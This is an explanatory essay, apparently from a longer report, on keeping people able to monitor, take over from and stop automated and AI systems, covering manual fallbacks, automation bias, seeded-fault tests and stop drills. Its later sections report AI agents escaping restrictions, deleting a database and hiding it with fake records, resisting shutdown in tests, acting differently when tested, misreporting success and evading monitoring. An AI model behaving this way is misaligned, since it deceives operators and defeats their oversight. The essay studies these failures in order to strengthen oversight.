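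Conventional automation is often a better fallback than manual work, because it is faster and doesn't require bringing back retired staff. However, it has to be independent of whatever disabled the AI. In Ukraine, the attackers took over the conventional control systems themselves, leaving only manual operation.

A human in the loop also won't help where harm occurs within a few seconds. The agencies acknowledge that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. For processes like controlling grid frequency, operators need hard limits that the AI can't change, like those on trading orders.

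The guidance is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how long a plant should be able to run without its AI, how many people that would take, or how often they should practise. An operator could comply by providing a manual mode that works for only an afternoon. The Ukrainian distributors needed theirs for more than two months, and most of Hydro needed its workarounds for six to eight weeks, so a month or two would be a reasonable starting point for any essential service.

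### Is manual capacity worth its cost and danger?

Companies remove manual controls for good reasons. The controls need maintenance, operators need training, and automation keeps staff away from molten metal and high-voltage switches. A manual fallback that prevents one rare disaster could easily cost more than the disaster would have, or injure more people.

Hydro's figures can be used to estimate roughly what manual capacity is worth to a manufacturer. Suppose an attack like the one in 2019 happens once in 20 years, and Hydro would have lost another 800 million kroner without any manual work. The capacity is then worth 40 million kroner a year, or about $27,000 for each of the 170 plants. That would pay for printed order books, a few restored buttons and several days of practice, but not for a standing crew that could run everything by hand, which most factories don't need.

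The case for manual capacity is much stronger for an electricity distributor. If Ukrainian customers had waited for remote control to return, they would have been without power for more than two months instead of six hours. The companies would surely have hurried the repair, but even a week without power in midwinter would have been 28 times as long as the actual outage. Most of this harm would have fallen on customers, which is a good reason for a regulator to require distributors to keep enough crews to restore power by hand, as Norway required Hydro to separate its power stations from the company network.

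The danger of manual work is harder to dismiss. If a plant had ten times as many accidents on a day of manual operation as on a normal day, two days of practice a year would raise its yearly total by about 5%. Whether the practice is worth that increase depends on how much worse the accidents would be if unpractised staff had to take over in an emergency. Operators can reduce the risk by practising on one production line at a time and by keeping safety devices such as guards and pressure relief valves working in manual mode.

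CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can cause unnecessary downtime and distract staff into making errors. If an operator sets the threshold for abandoning the AI too low, staff will do dangerous manual work when nothing is wrong, but if the threshold is too high, they may switch to manual control too late.

For some processes, manual operation will always be more dangerous than stopping. People can't control a fast chemical reaction by turning valves, and they can't balance the output of 400,000 solar installations by hand. In a chemical plant, the operator should spend the money on a shutdown system that works without the main control system. A grid can't shut down harmlessly, so its operators need inverters with safe settings from the start and a record of where each inverter is, in case the settings are wrong.

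## Keeping people able to take over

If an operator can't call on retirees the way Norsk Hydro did, it has to maintain manual skills in staff who almost never use them.

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why it is so hard to keep people able to take over. She wrote mainly about process plants, such as chemical works, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which usually means watching the automation and taking over when it fails. But taking over requires practice, which people no longer get when the automation does the work.

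She compared how experts and novices do a simple job, moving a process to a new level. An expert makes a few adjustments and the output moves smoothly, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may now control the plant like a novice. They will also be taking over when something has already gone wrong, so they will need more skill than usual.

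Operators may also not know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has only been watching doesn't have that feel when the alarm sounds. If they need 15 minutes to understand the situation and serious harm is 10 minutes away, they will be too late, however skilled they are.

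*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army study of air defence, treats skill decay and loss of situation awareness as separate problems. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. One of Hydro's retirees might have had plenty of skill but no situation awareness on the first morning back, while a new supervisor who watches the screens closely might know the situation well but lack the skill.

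### Noticing in time

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began missing more jumps within the first half hour. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that when very little happens, even highly motivated people can't keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

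In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had forty people use a desktop flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

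After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant routine were doing much worse. They caught about a third of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the variable routine caught about four-fifths. When people only had to monitor, they did it very well, and it made no difference which routine they had.

That last result is more hopeful than Bainbridge's argument, though each session lasted only about as long as she thought people could stay attentive. The result suggests that people stop checking a steady machine when other work competes for their attention, as it does in most control rooms. The malfunctions also came far more often than they would in a power station. Real operators wait months or years between failures, which probably makes them less watchful, but a two-hour experiment can't measure how much.

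In a 1995 study, Endsley and Kiris had participants make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, and then carry on after it failed. People with lower situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who had kept more control while the program was working lost less awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was that people had stopped working out answers themselves and begun passively receiving them. Participants had hardly any time to forget how to navigate, so the delay is good evidence that people can struggle to take over even when their skills are intact.

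### Accepting a wrong answer

An alert person can still defer to a machine that is wrong. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 9,000 adults in nine countries, using a task like those in air defence. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

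People who knew least about AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% among people who knew somewhat more, then fell to 16% among those who knew most, so a little knowledge seems to make people more deferential than none. People who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice also changed their answers less often (18% of the time) than those who had got them all wrong (more than 25%).

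Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. The fall at the top is also based on few people, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The participants were members of the public taking a survey, with no lives at stake.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had been to university. When the AI's advice was wrong in the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the comparison group about 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing as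 for one still in training, and cared little whether the adviser was an AI or a person.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students. Cadets got 77% of the practice identifications right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The two surveys were also three years apart, a period in which many people began using chatbots. Kahn and her co-authors adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI, and the gap remained, but the groups could differ in ways they didn't measure. Training a randomly chosen half of the cadets first would be a much better test.

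The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably includes many people who kept an answer that was already correct. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so taken literally, the figure would mean that people rejected it about nine times out of ten.

### Keeping the skill

The most widely discussed recent evidence of skill loss comes from doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas,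 growths that can turn into cancer, fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of 795 patients before to 22.4% of 648 patients after.

A before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other simultaneous changes. In this case, the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more rushed. Detection in the examinations that used AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier 28.4%. Because AI usually raises detection, lost skill probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that took years to build. The doctors may instead have got used to letting the AI direct their attention, a habit they could break.

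Airline pilots provide some evidence against rapid skill loss. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even though they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. This suggests that Bainbridge was too pessimistic about manual skills but right about mental ones. However, the sample was small, and nobody had measured how well these pilots flew before they started relying on automation.

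#### People who never had it

New staff may never learn the skill. Several experiments have tested whether people learn less when AI helps them, and the answer seems to depend on what the AI does.

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better during practice than those without one, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody had AI. Other students practised with a chatbot that gave hints teachers had helped design and avoided giving away answers. They did even better in practice, and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

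*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found a similar loss among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The AI users weren't significantly faster either. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the quiz than those who let it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

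AI can also help people learn more. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025), 194 Harvard physics students studied one topic in class and another with an AI tutor built for the course. They learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

All three experiments tested people soon after they had studied, and none required anyone to take over from a failing machine. They still suggest how the hospital with the automated dispensary should train new pharmacists. Trainees could get better at the job if the machine has them check a dose and then explains their mistake, but they may never learn to do it if the machine simply fills the prescription.

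### What operators can do about it

#### Hours of manual work

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let people control the process by hand for a short period in every shift. Some operators would do so willingly. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual.

The best evidence for this is about whether people notice failures. In a 1996 experiment with a similar flight simulator, Parasuraman, Molloy and Mustapha Mouloua gave an automated monitoring task back to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session. When the automation resumed, these people caught significantly more of its failures than people whose task had stayed automated throughout. Ten minutes of manual work is a small demand, but the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

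There is less evidence that an occasional hour of practice preserves skill for years, and such limited practice almost certainly can't create skill. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) cites estimates that a novice needs 5,000 to 10,000 hours of practice to become an expert at a complex activity, depending on what counts as an expert. At one hour per shift and 220 shifts a year, 5,000 hours would take almost 23 years. An operator therefore has to give new staff a long period of manual work or simulator training before putting them in charge of the automation.

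Running the plant manually during normal operation mostly teaches people how it behaves when nothing is wrong, so they need another way to practise for failures.

#### Simulators

Bainbridge argued that a primitive simulator is enough to teach the basic behaviour of a process, but that people can learn fast and accurate reactions only on a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of. She therefore recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies, and thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

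The US Army had made much the same mistake with the rote drills it gave its Patriot crews before the shootdowns of 2003. Hawley and colleagues found that much of the training resembled free play. Crews worked through a scenario without close supervision and without learning which of their decisions had been bad, or why. A trainee could pass a test on every individual task and still not understand the air battle. The researchers recommended building practice sessions roughly like this:

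1. Study the job as it is now, and list the skills it requires.
2. Write events into the scenario that call for each skill, such as a friendly aircraft that the computer labels as a missile.
3. Decide beforehand what counts as an acceptable response.
4. Have an expert watch the crew and explain straight afterwards what was good or bad about its decisions.
5. Repeat the parts that went badly, and let people finish when they are good enough, however long that takes.

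The Defense Science Board wanted the training scenarios to include "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agreed, but warned against just replaying the surprises of 2003, because the next war would bring others. Crews should learn that the computer will usually be right but sometimes wrong. If the training overemphasizes the computer's errors, crews may start ignoring good advice.

These recommendations are sensible, but the evidence for them is indirect. The researchers read documents, interviewed people, watched Patriot crews train and drew on general research about how people become experts. They didn't compare crews trained the new way with crews trained the old way. The US Navy reached similar conclusions about its Aegis crews after more than ten years of research, which makes the advice more credible. It also found that crews have to practise as teams, because competent individuals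 don't necessarily make a competent crew.

#### Rotation

If people watch well for only about 20 or 30 minutes, operators can replace them that often. European airports already do this with the staff who check X-ray images of cabin bags. These staff normally have to stop after 20 minutes and do something else for at least ten.

Rotation takes more people. Filling a seat around the clock takes about four full-time staff, or about 13 if each spends only a third of their time watching. But they can do useful work the rest of the time, and some of it could be manual, which would also help them keep their skills.

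But airport screeners can judge each bag separately, while power station operators need to know what the plant has been doing. If an operator needs 15 minutes to get a feel for the plant, changing operators every 20 minutes leaves each one only five minutes to use that understanding. It would make more sense for people in a control room to swap tasks among themselves while continuing to follow the same process. Moving people to a different job every year or two can do harm for the same reason. Hawley and colleagues list the Army's job progression practices among the main obstacles to building expert crews.

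#### Real decisions

Operators can also have people do part of the work all the time. In a later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task at different levels of automation. In normal conditions they performed best when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered less well from automation failures if they had played no part in carrying out the actions. An operator that wants people to be good at taking over may therefore have to accept somewhat worse performance in normal conditions.

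The decisions people make have to matter, because clicking "approve" is barely different from watching. Citigroup's trader, for example, overrode 646 warnings at once, and people who approve an AI agent's actions face the same problem. The hospital could instead ask pharmacists to work out the dose for every complicated prescription before the machine shows its answer. This would give them regular practice, and any disagreement would show that either the pharmacist or the machine had made a mistake.

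This can backfire if it doubles the work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they made every decision themselves and then also had to check the computer's. The hospital should therefore give people a few prescriptions that require judgment and leave routine tablets to the machine.

### Should oversight depend on people watching?

Many specialists think that no training will make people good at watching automation for hours. Hawley and colleagues consider it well established that "humans make very poor system monitors". Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. It also concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. If so, a regulator that accepts a person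 monitoring a screen as a safeguard is relying on something people can't do.

The West Point results are a reason to doubt the claim about bias, since some groups are clearly less prone to it than others, and training may be part of the reason. But the cadets' survey took about 12 minutes, so it offers no evidence about long watches. The specialists seem to be right about those, and operators should use automatic alarms to detect rare faults.

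Bainbridge had already reached this conclusion, but she saw that somebody would then have to notice when the alarm wasn't working. She suggested adding alarms on the alarms where necessary. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a good one can hide a growing fault. For example, if a pipe is leaking, the controller may pump harder to keep the pressure steady, and the screen will look normal until the pump reaches its limit. An alarm on how hard the pump is working would catch the leak much earlier.

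Bainbridge thought a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, if a failure can do serious harm within seconds. She wrote that if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

People still have to handle faults that have no alarm and decide how to respond to unexpected alarms. The evidence against having people monitor systems for long periods doesn't apply to this work, which they can practise. But they can do it only for decisions they are able to judge. Bainbridge pointed out that a computer may weigh more information than any person could, and do it faster, so its supervisor can't check each decision and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

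Her last irony was that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training. Suppose a plant's automation fails once every ten years and five crews share the shifts. Each crew will face a failure about once in 50 years, which is longer than a career, so most operators will retire without seeing one. Those who do see one will have only their training to rely on.

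## Detecting lost control before it is needed

An operator whose automation fails once in ten years needs to find out before the next failure whether its staff can still intervene. It can look for signs that they have lost the ability, and it can test the staff.

### Warning signs

The table lists signs to look for in the operator's own organisation. The thresholds for action are rules of thumb, and each operator should adjust them to how quickly its system can do harm. "Documented" means the sign was present before a known failure.

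| Warning sign | How to measure it | When to act | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The time to intervene exceeds the time to harm | Time a drill from the start of the fault until the system stops | The drill takes more than half the estimated time to harm | Documented: Compound needed a week to pause payouts that did harm within hours |
| Nobody has used the stop for months | Record the date of its last live use | It is older than the planned interval between drills | Reasoning |
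| Few staff can run the fallback | Count those who have run it without help in the past year | They couldn't cover every shift until the automation is repaired | Documented: nobody on Norsk Hydro's staff had run some machines by hand |
| Alerts go unread | Find the share that someone reads within the time to harm | Staff miss a serious alert, or the backlog keeps growing | Documented: Knight's 97 e-mails |
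| Overrides approach zero | Count overrides per 1,000 decisions | The rate halves and nobody can explain why | Reasoning |
| Nobody can name who may order a halt | Ask staff on every shift, including nights | Two people give different answers | Partly documented: Knight had no procedure for disconnecting its router |
| People call stopping unthinkable | Ask managers each year what a stop of an hour, a day and a week would cost | Nobody can give a figure, or it exceeds the harm from a plausible fault | Reasoning |

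The documented signs come from investigations that began after something had gone wrong, so they don't show how many organisations have the same signs but no accident. Some of the trading firms in the FCA's 2025 review kept lists of algorithms that didn't name the people allowed to operate them. At some firms, a few staff handled a large volume of alerts about possible market abuse. The FCA reported these as weaknesses and didn't link them to any failure. Finding such a sign is therefore a good reason to test whether people still have control, but it is weak evidence that they have already lost it.

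An operator that measures how long it takes to intervene should time detection, review and shutdown separately. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a case disclosed by OpenAI in which an AI agent got round its restrictions to reach an outside chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another 2.5 hours. About nine-tenths of the delay came after the review began, so a faster alarm would have saved at most 15 minutes.

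### Signs in the AI itself

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed warning signs of a different sort. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published that February, adapt a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. An "indicator" is something to watch for, and an "indication" is evidence that it is happening. They list seven indicators for general-purpose AI systems:

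- Scheming means covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to cooperate.
- Manipulation means finding and exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- Deception means systematically creating false beliefs in people.
- Self-preservation means avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition means obtaining access, permissions or human help beyond the system's limits.
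- Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that works in training but leads to the wrong behaviour in new situations.
- Model and behaviour drift means gradually losing safety properties during use.

The framework then grades the overall danger from 0 to 5:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
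| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms have failed, corrections don't work and harm is occurring on a large scale |

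Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors don't say what the current level is, and their criteria would make it hard to determine. They discuss the coding agent that wiped a company's production database in 2025. By their account, it also created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion, and wrongly told its user that the data couldn't be restored. As an isolated incident that people soon contained, this belongs at level 2. But they find deception, self-preservation, scheming and concealment in the incident, and the company suffered harm. That matches most of level 4, and the framework doesn't make clear whether all of a level's criteria have to hold.

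The IST framework's indicators also don't match its definition of loss of control. All seven are behaviours of the AI, but the definition is about whether the operator can still prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. A well-behaved AI running the hospital's automated dispensary could stay at level 0 for ten years while the last pharmacists who could work without it retired. An AI with worrying behaviour is also less dangerous if its operator stopped it successfully last week. The framework and the table of operators' signs therefore complement each other.

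### Why few overrides can mean two things

Of the operator's signs, a falling number of overrides is the easiest to misread. Say the dispensary fills 10,000 prescriptions a month and pharmacists correctly override six. The machine may have made six mistakes, all of which the pharmacists caught. Or it may have made 120, of which they caught 5%. Leaving aside cases where they wrongly overrule the machine,

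overrides = mistakes × share caught

and the hospital knows only the left-hand side. If overrides fall to three the next month, the machine may have improved or the pharmacists may have stopped looking.

According to Data Protection Report (2019), Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, thinks monitoring should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Their decisions may then count as fully automated in law. Later draft guidance still requires human involvement to be active, not tokenistic, according to Inside Privacy. In *Human review*, the ICO tells organisations to log every override and the reasons for it.

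*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep up the appearance of control. It recommends looking at the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate a case, near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. These are better measures than a raw count of overrides, but an override log still contains only the mistakes that somebody caught. To learn about the mistakes nobody caught, the hospital has to know in advance where some mistakes are.

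### Seeded faults

A seeded fault is an error that an operator inserts on purpose to test whether the people watching catch it. Suppose a hospital adds 20 wrong doses to a month's machine-generated prescriptions and the pharmacists catch 12, or 60%. If they also caught six of the machine's real mistakes that month, it probably made about ten (6 ÷ 0.6), and they missed about four. This estimate works only if the seeded mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones.

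*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a paper on checking AI in science, describes a procedure that other operators could adapt. Someone works out the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and then introduces a single known error. The test compares results with and without an explicit request to look for errors. At the hospital, a separate check would also have to remove every deliberately wrong dose before it left the pharmacy, whether or not a pharmacist had caught it.

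Twenty faults give only a rough estimate of the share of mistakes the pharmacists catch. The 95% interval around 12 out of 20 runs from about 39% to 78%, so they may be missing most mistakes or fewer than a quarter of them. If they caught 120 out of 200, the interval would be about 53% to 67%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many faults. A larger sample also lets the hospital compare day and night shifts, or wrong doses and wrong drugs. But if the faults are too easy to catch, a larger sample will make the hospital more confident in the wrong figure.

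Airports have the most experience with seeded faults. Their software adds images of weapons to between 1% and 4% of the X-ray images screeners see, and immediately tells the screeners whether they caught one. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the image tests had nearly 50% better odds of passing a covert test, so the image tests measure a useful skill.

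But screeners caught 79% of the real items and a larger share of the projected weapons. One likely reason is that some projected weapons look artificial. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. An operator can check its own seeded faults for this problem by comparing them with real faults that surface later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record, for each defect in work done by AI, whether a person had reviewed the work and how long the defect went undiscovered.

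Judging an individual takes many more tests. Buser and colleagues cite a recommendation that a score that affects someone's job should have a reliability of at least 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation between people's scores reflects real differences between them. Screeners needed an average of 214 tests each to reach this. If the hospital spread 20 seeded faults a month among ten pharmacists, it would need nearly nine years to give each of them that many tests. It should therefore use the results to judge the checking process, not to discipline a pharmacist who missed two.

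The vigilance experiments showed that reviewers are worse at finding things that almost never occur, so seeded faults also help keep them alert. But seeded faults can also make reviewers less alert. When the software confirms that it hasn't added a weapon to a bag, an airport screener may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Airports therefore also need covert tests with real objects.

According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors with deliberately planted failures, but as of November 2026 nobody had published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

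### From noticing to stopping

Someone who spots a fault still has to get the system stopped. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the effectiveness of oversight depend on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them and whether the available interventions work. Suppose an operator estimates the chance of success at each step:

- People notice the fault in time (0.9).
- They diagnose it well enough to know that they should stop the system (0.8).
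- They reach somebody with the authority to order a halt (0.9).
- The switch works (0.95).

If these chances are independent, the probability that the operator will stop the system is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 62%. Each step succeeds at least 80% of the time, but the whole sequence fails more than one time in three. These figures are a reason to spend money on diagnosis rather than on the switch. Improving diagnosis from 0.8 to 0.95 would raise the total to 73%, while a perfect switch would raise it only to 65%.

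The steps' chances of success usually aren't independent. With the same four figures, the chance that all four steps succeed could be anywhere from 55% to 80%. It is 55% if no two steps fail on the same occasion, because the failure rates then add up to 45%, and 80% if the other steps fail only when diagnosis fails too.

Worse, an outage like Facebook's can lower all four chances at once. If they fall to 60%, 50%, 50% and 50%, the chance that all four steps succeed is 7.5%. The operator should therefore estimate each chance for a particular emergency, assuming the earlier steps have gone as they would in that emergency.

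Backups are also less useful when they can fail for the same reason. Two independent switches that each fail one time in 20 will both fail one time in 400. If both depend on the same network and fail only when it does, they will both fail one time in 20, the same rate as a single switch.

### Stop drills

In a live stop drill, people stop the real system, which tests every step together. Technology companies have published the most about this kind of testing. Netflix wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers in its live service during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Google has run disaster exercises since 2006, and Facebook ran "storm" drills. Engineers call this practice chaos engineering. They first define normal service in measurable terms and predict that it will continue. Then they cause a realistic fault and look for any difference,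 while limiting how much of the service the experiment can affect.

These tests mostly check whether a service keeps running when part of it breaks. An operator that wants to check whether people can stop a system could adapt the method like this:

1. Write down who should notice the fault, who should order the halt and how long each part should take.
2. Rehearse on a copy of the system, then choose a small part of the real one, such as one hospital ward.
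3. Get the fallback running. Appoint someone to call off the drill, and agree on the conditions for doing so.
4. Tell the crew which month the drill will be in, but not the day.
5. Introduce a harmless fault and record when people notice it, diagnose it, decide and act.
6. Have them use the real stop, and check from outside the system that it has stopped acting.
7. Restart the system and time that as well, since Amazon's recovery in 2025 took much longer than its repair.
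8. Fix what went wrong, then repeat the drill with a larger part of the system.

#### How often

The right interval depends on how quickly a stop can break without anyone noticing. If this happens *r* times a year and the operator tests the stop every *T* years, safety engineers estimate the chance that it is broken when needed as roughly

*r* × *T* ÷ 2

because a break will, on average, happen halfway between two tests. A switch that breaks once in ten years and gets a yearly test is therefore broken about 5% of the time, which gives the 0.95 used above. Monthly tests would cut this to about 0.4%. American standards require hospitals to run their emergency generators every month. British trading rules, as the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys summarises them, require firms to assess their compliance every year, kill switch included.

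Drills cost money too. If a drill costs *c*, emergencies happen *e* times a year and a failed stop loses *L*, the cheapest interval is

*T* = √(2*c* ÷ (*r* × *e* × *L*))

If an emergency occurs once every ten years and a failed switch would then lose the hospital $4 million, the hospital should drill every six months when a stop costs $5,000, as in the first year. When a stop costs $2 million, as in the tenth year, the same formula gives an interval of about ten years. An operator that depends heavily on a machine can therefore justify, on financial grounds, never practising how to stop it. The hospital could still drill cheaply by stopping the machine for one ward at a time. The formula also covers only the switch, and staff may need more frequent practice because people leave and skills fade.

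#### The risk of the drill itself

A live test can cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. Operators had disabled safety systems to run the test. An operator should call off any drill that requires switching off another safeguard, and should avoid holding drills when the fallback is already under strain.

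Some systems are too dangerous to stop for practice. Chemical plants partly test their emergency shutdown valves by moving a valve a short way and back without interrupting production. This shows that the valve isn't stuck, but not that it would close completely. An aluminium smelter could practise stopping one cell, or test everything up to the final command. It would then need another way to check the last step, such as using the real stop during planned maintenance.

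### False alarms

Operators could catch every fault by stopping the system constantly, so they also have to count unnecessary stops. Suppose the hospital adds an alarm that catches nine of the machine's ten monthly mistakes but also goes off for 1% of correct prescriptions. That is about 100 false alarms a month, so only about 8% of alarms are real. Pharmacists who investigate every alarm will soon expect each one to be false.

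False alarms also raise the amount of harm that justifies halting the whole machine. With an 8% chance that an alarm is real, a $5,000 stop has to prevent more than about $60,000 of harm, and a $2 million stop more than $24 million. The hospital should respond to a single alarm by holding back one prescription, which costs very little, and save the full stop for stronger evidence. If it had two independent alarms with the same error rates and acted only when both went off, nearly nine out of ten warnings would be real, but it would catch about eight mistakes a month instead of nine.

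People also need to know that they won't get into trouble for a false alarm. The ICO wants reviewers to be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding an AI system, according to Data Protection Report. The same should apply to anyone who orders a halt in good faith.

### Measures that staff learn to game

Once managers judge people by a number, people find ways to improve it. Pharmacists with a target for overrides can meet it by overruling harmless decisions. Staff who must open every alert can click through the alerts without reading them. A crew that knows the date of a drill can study the instructions the night before.

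It helps to pair each measure with one that gets worse when people cheat. The hospital could report both the share of seeded faults that pharmacists catch and the share of correct prescriptions they reject. Some of the trading firms in the FCA's review randomly rechecked alerts that staff had closed, which would expose staff who closed them unread. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping", in which organisations give reviewers deliberately misleading information to make sure the reviewers' input is meaningful.

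Scores can become inflated even when nobody cheats. At an airport studied by Buser and colleagues, screeners caught more projected weapons as the years went by. The researchers couldn't tell from the data whether the screeners had become better at the job or had come to recognise the images. As scores bunched together near the top, it took about twice as many tests to tell good screeners from weaker ones. The researchers advise airports to replace more of the easy images when the average score approaches 90%.

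Organisations also have reason to prefer flattering results. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined tests at the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens American air passengers. In 2015 the TSA found that one of its covert testing programmes was unreliable and had probably made screeners look better than they were. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests. The GAO also found that the TSA's records of projected-image tests were incomplete for every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software.

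Accurate tests don't help if nobody acts on the results. Defense Daily, reporting on a later GAO audit, says TSA inspectors had found nine security weaknesses in covert tests since 2015 and submitted them to a formal process for fixing them. By September 2018, that process had resolved none of them.

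## Keeping AI agents stoppable

AI agents like Summer Yue's email assistant carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's payment system. Much of what operators have learned from trading software, weapons and networks also applies to these agents. For example, a hard limit works on an agent's payments for the same reason it works on a trader's orders.

AI agents are harder to stop than most older automation. Knight Capital's router could only send orders to exchanges, so disconnecting it would have stopped the unwanted orders. An agent can change files, send emails and start other programs on several companies' computers during a single task. Halting the agent doesn't undo these actions, and the programs it started may keep running.

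An agent's errors are also harder to predict. Knight's fault did the same thing whenever an order triggered it, whereas an agent may handle the same task differently on two attempts. It may also behave differently in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how agents built on six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results greatly, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The better behaviour in real use is reassuring, but the next model could behave worse in real use than in tests. An operator therefore learns less from a drill with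 an agent than from one with a router.

Agents may also work around a restriction. A trading system that reaches its limit stops sending orders, but developers train agents to try another approach when the first one fails. In controlled tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. Operators therefore need to put restrictions where the agent can't change them. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and considering what else each tool would let it do.

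Operators also cannot rely on an agent's own account of its work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. At that rate, a programmer who ran five sessions a day would get a seriously misleading report about once every ten days.

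### From approving to monitoring

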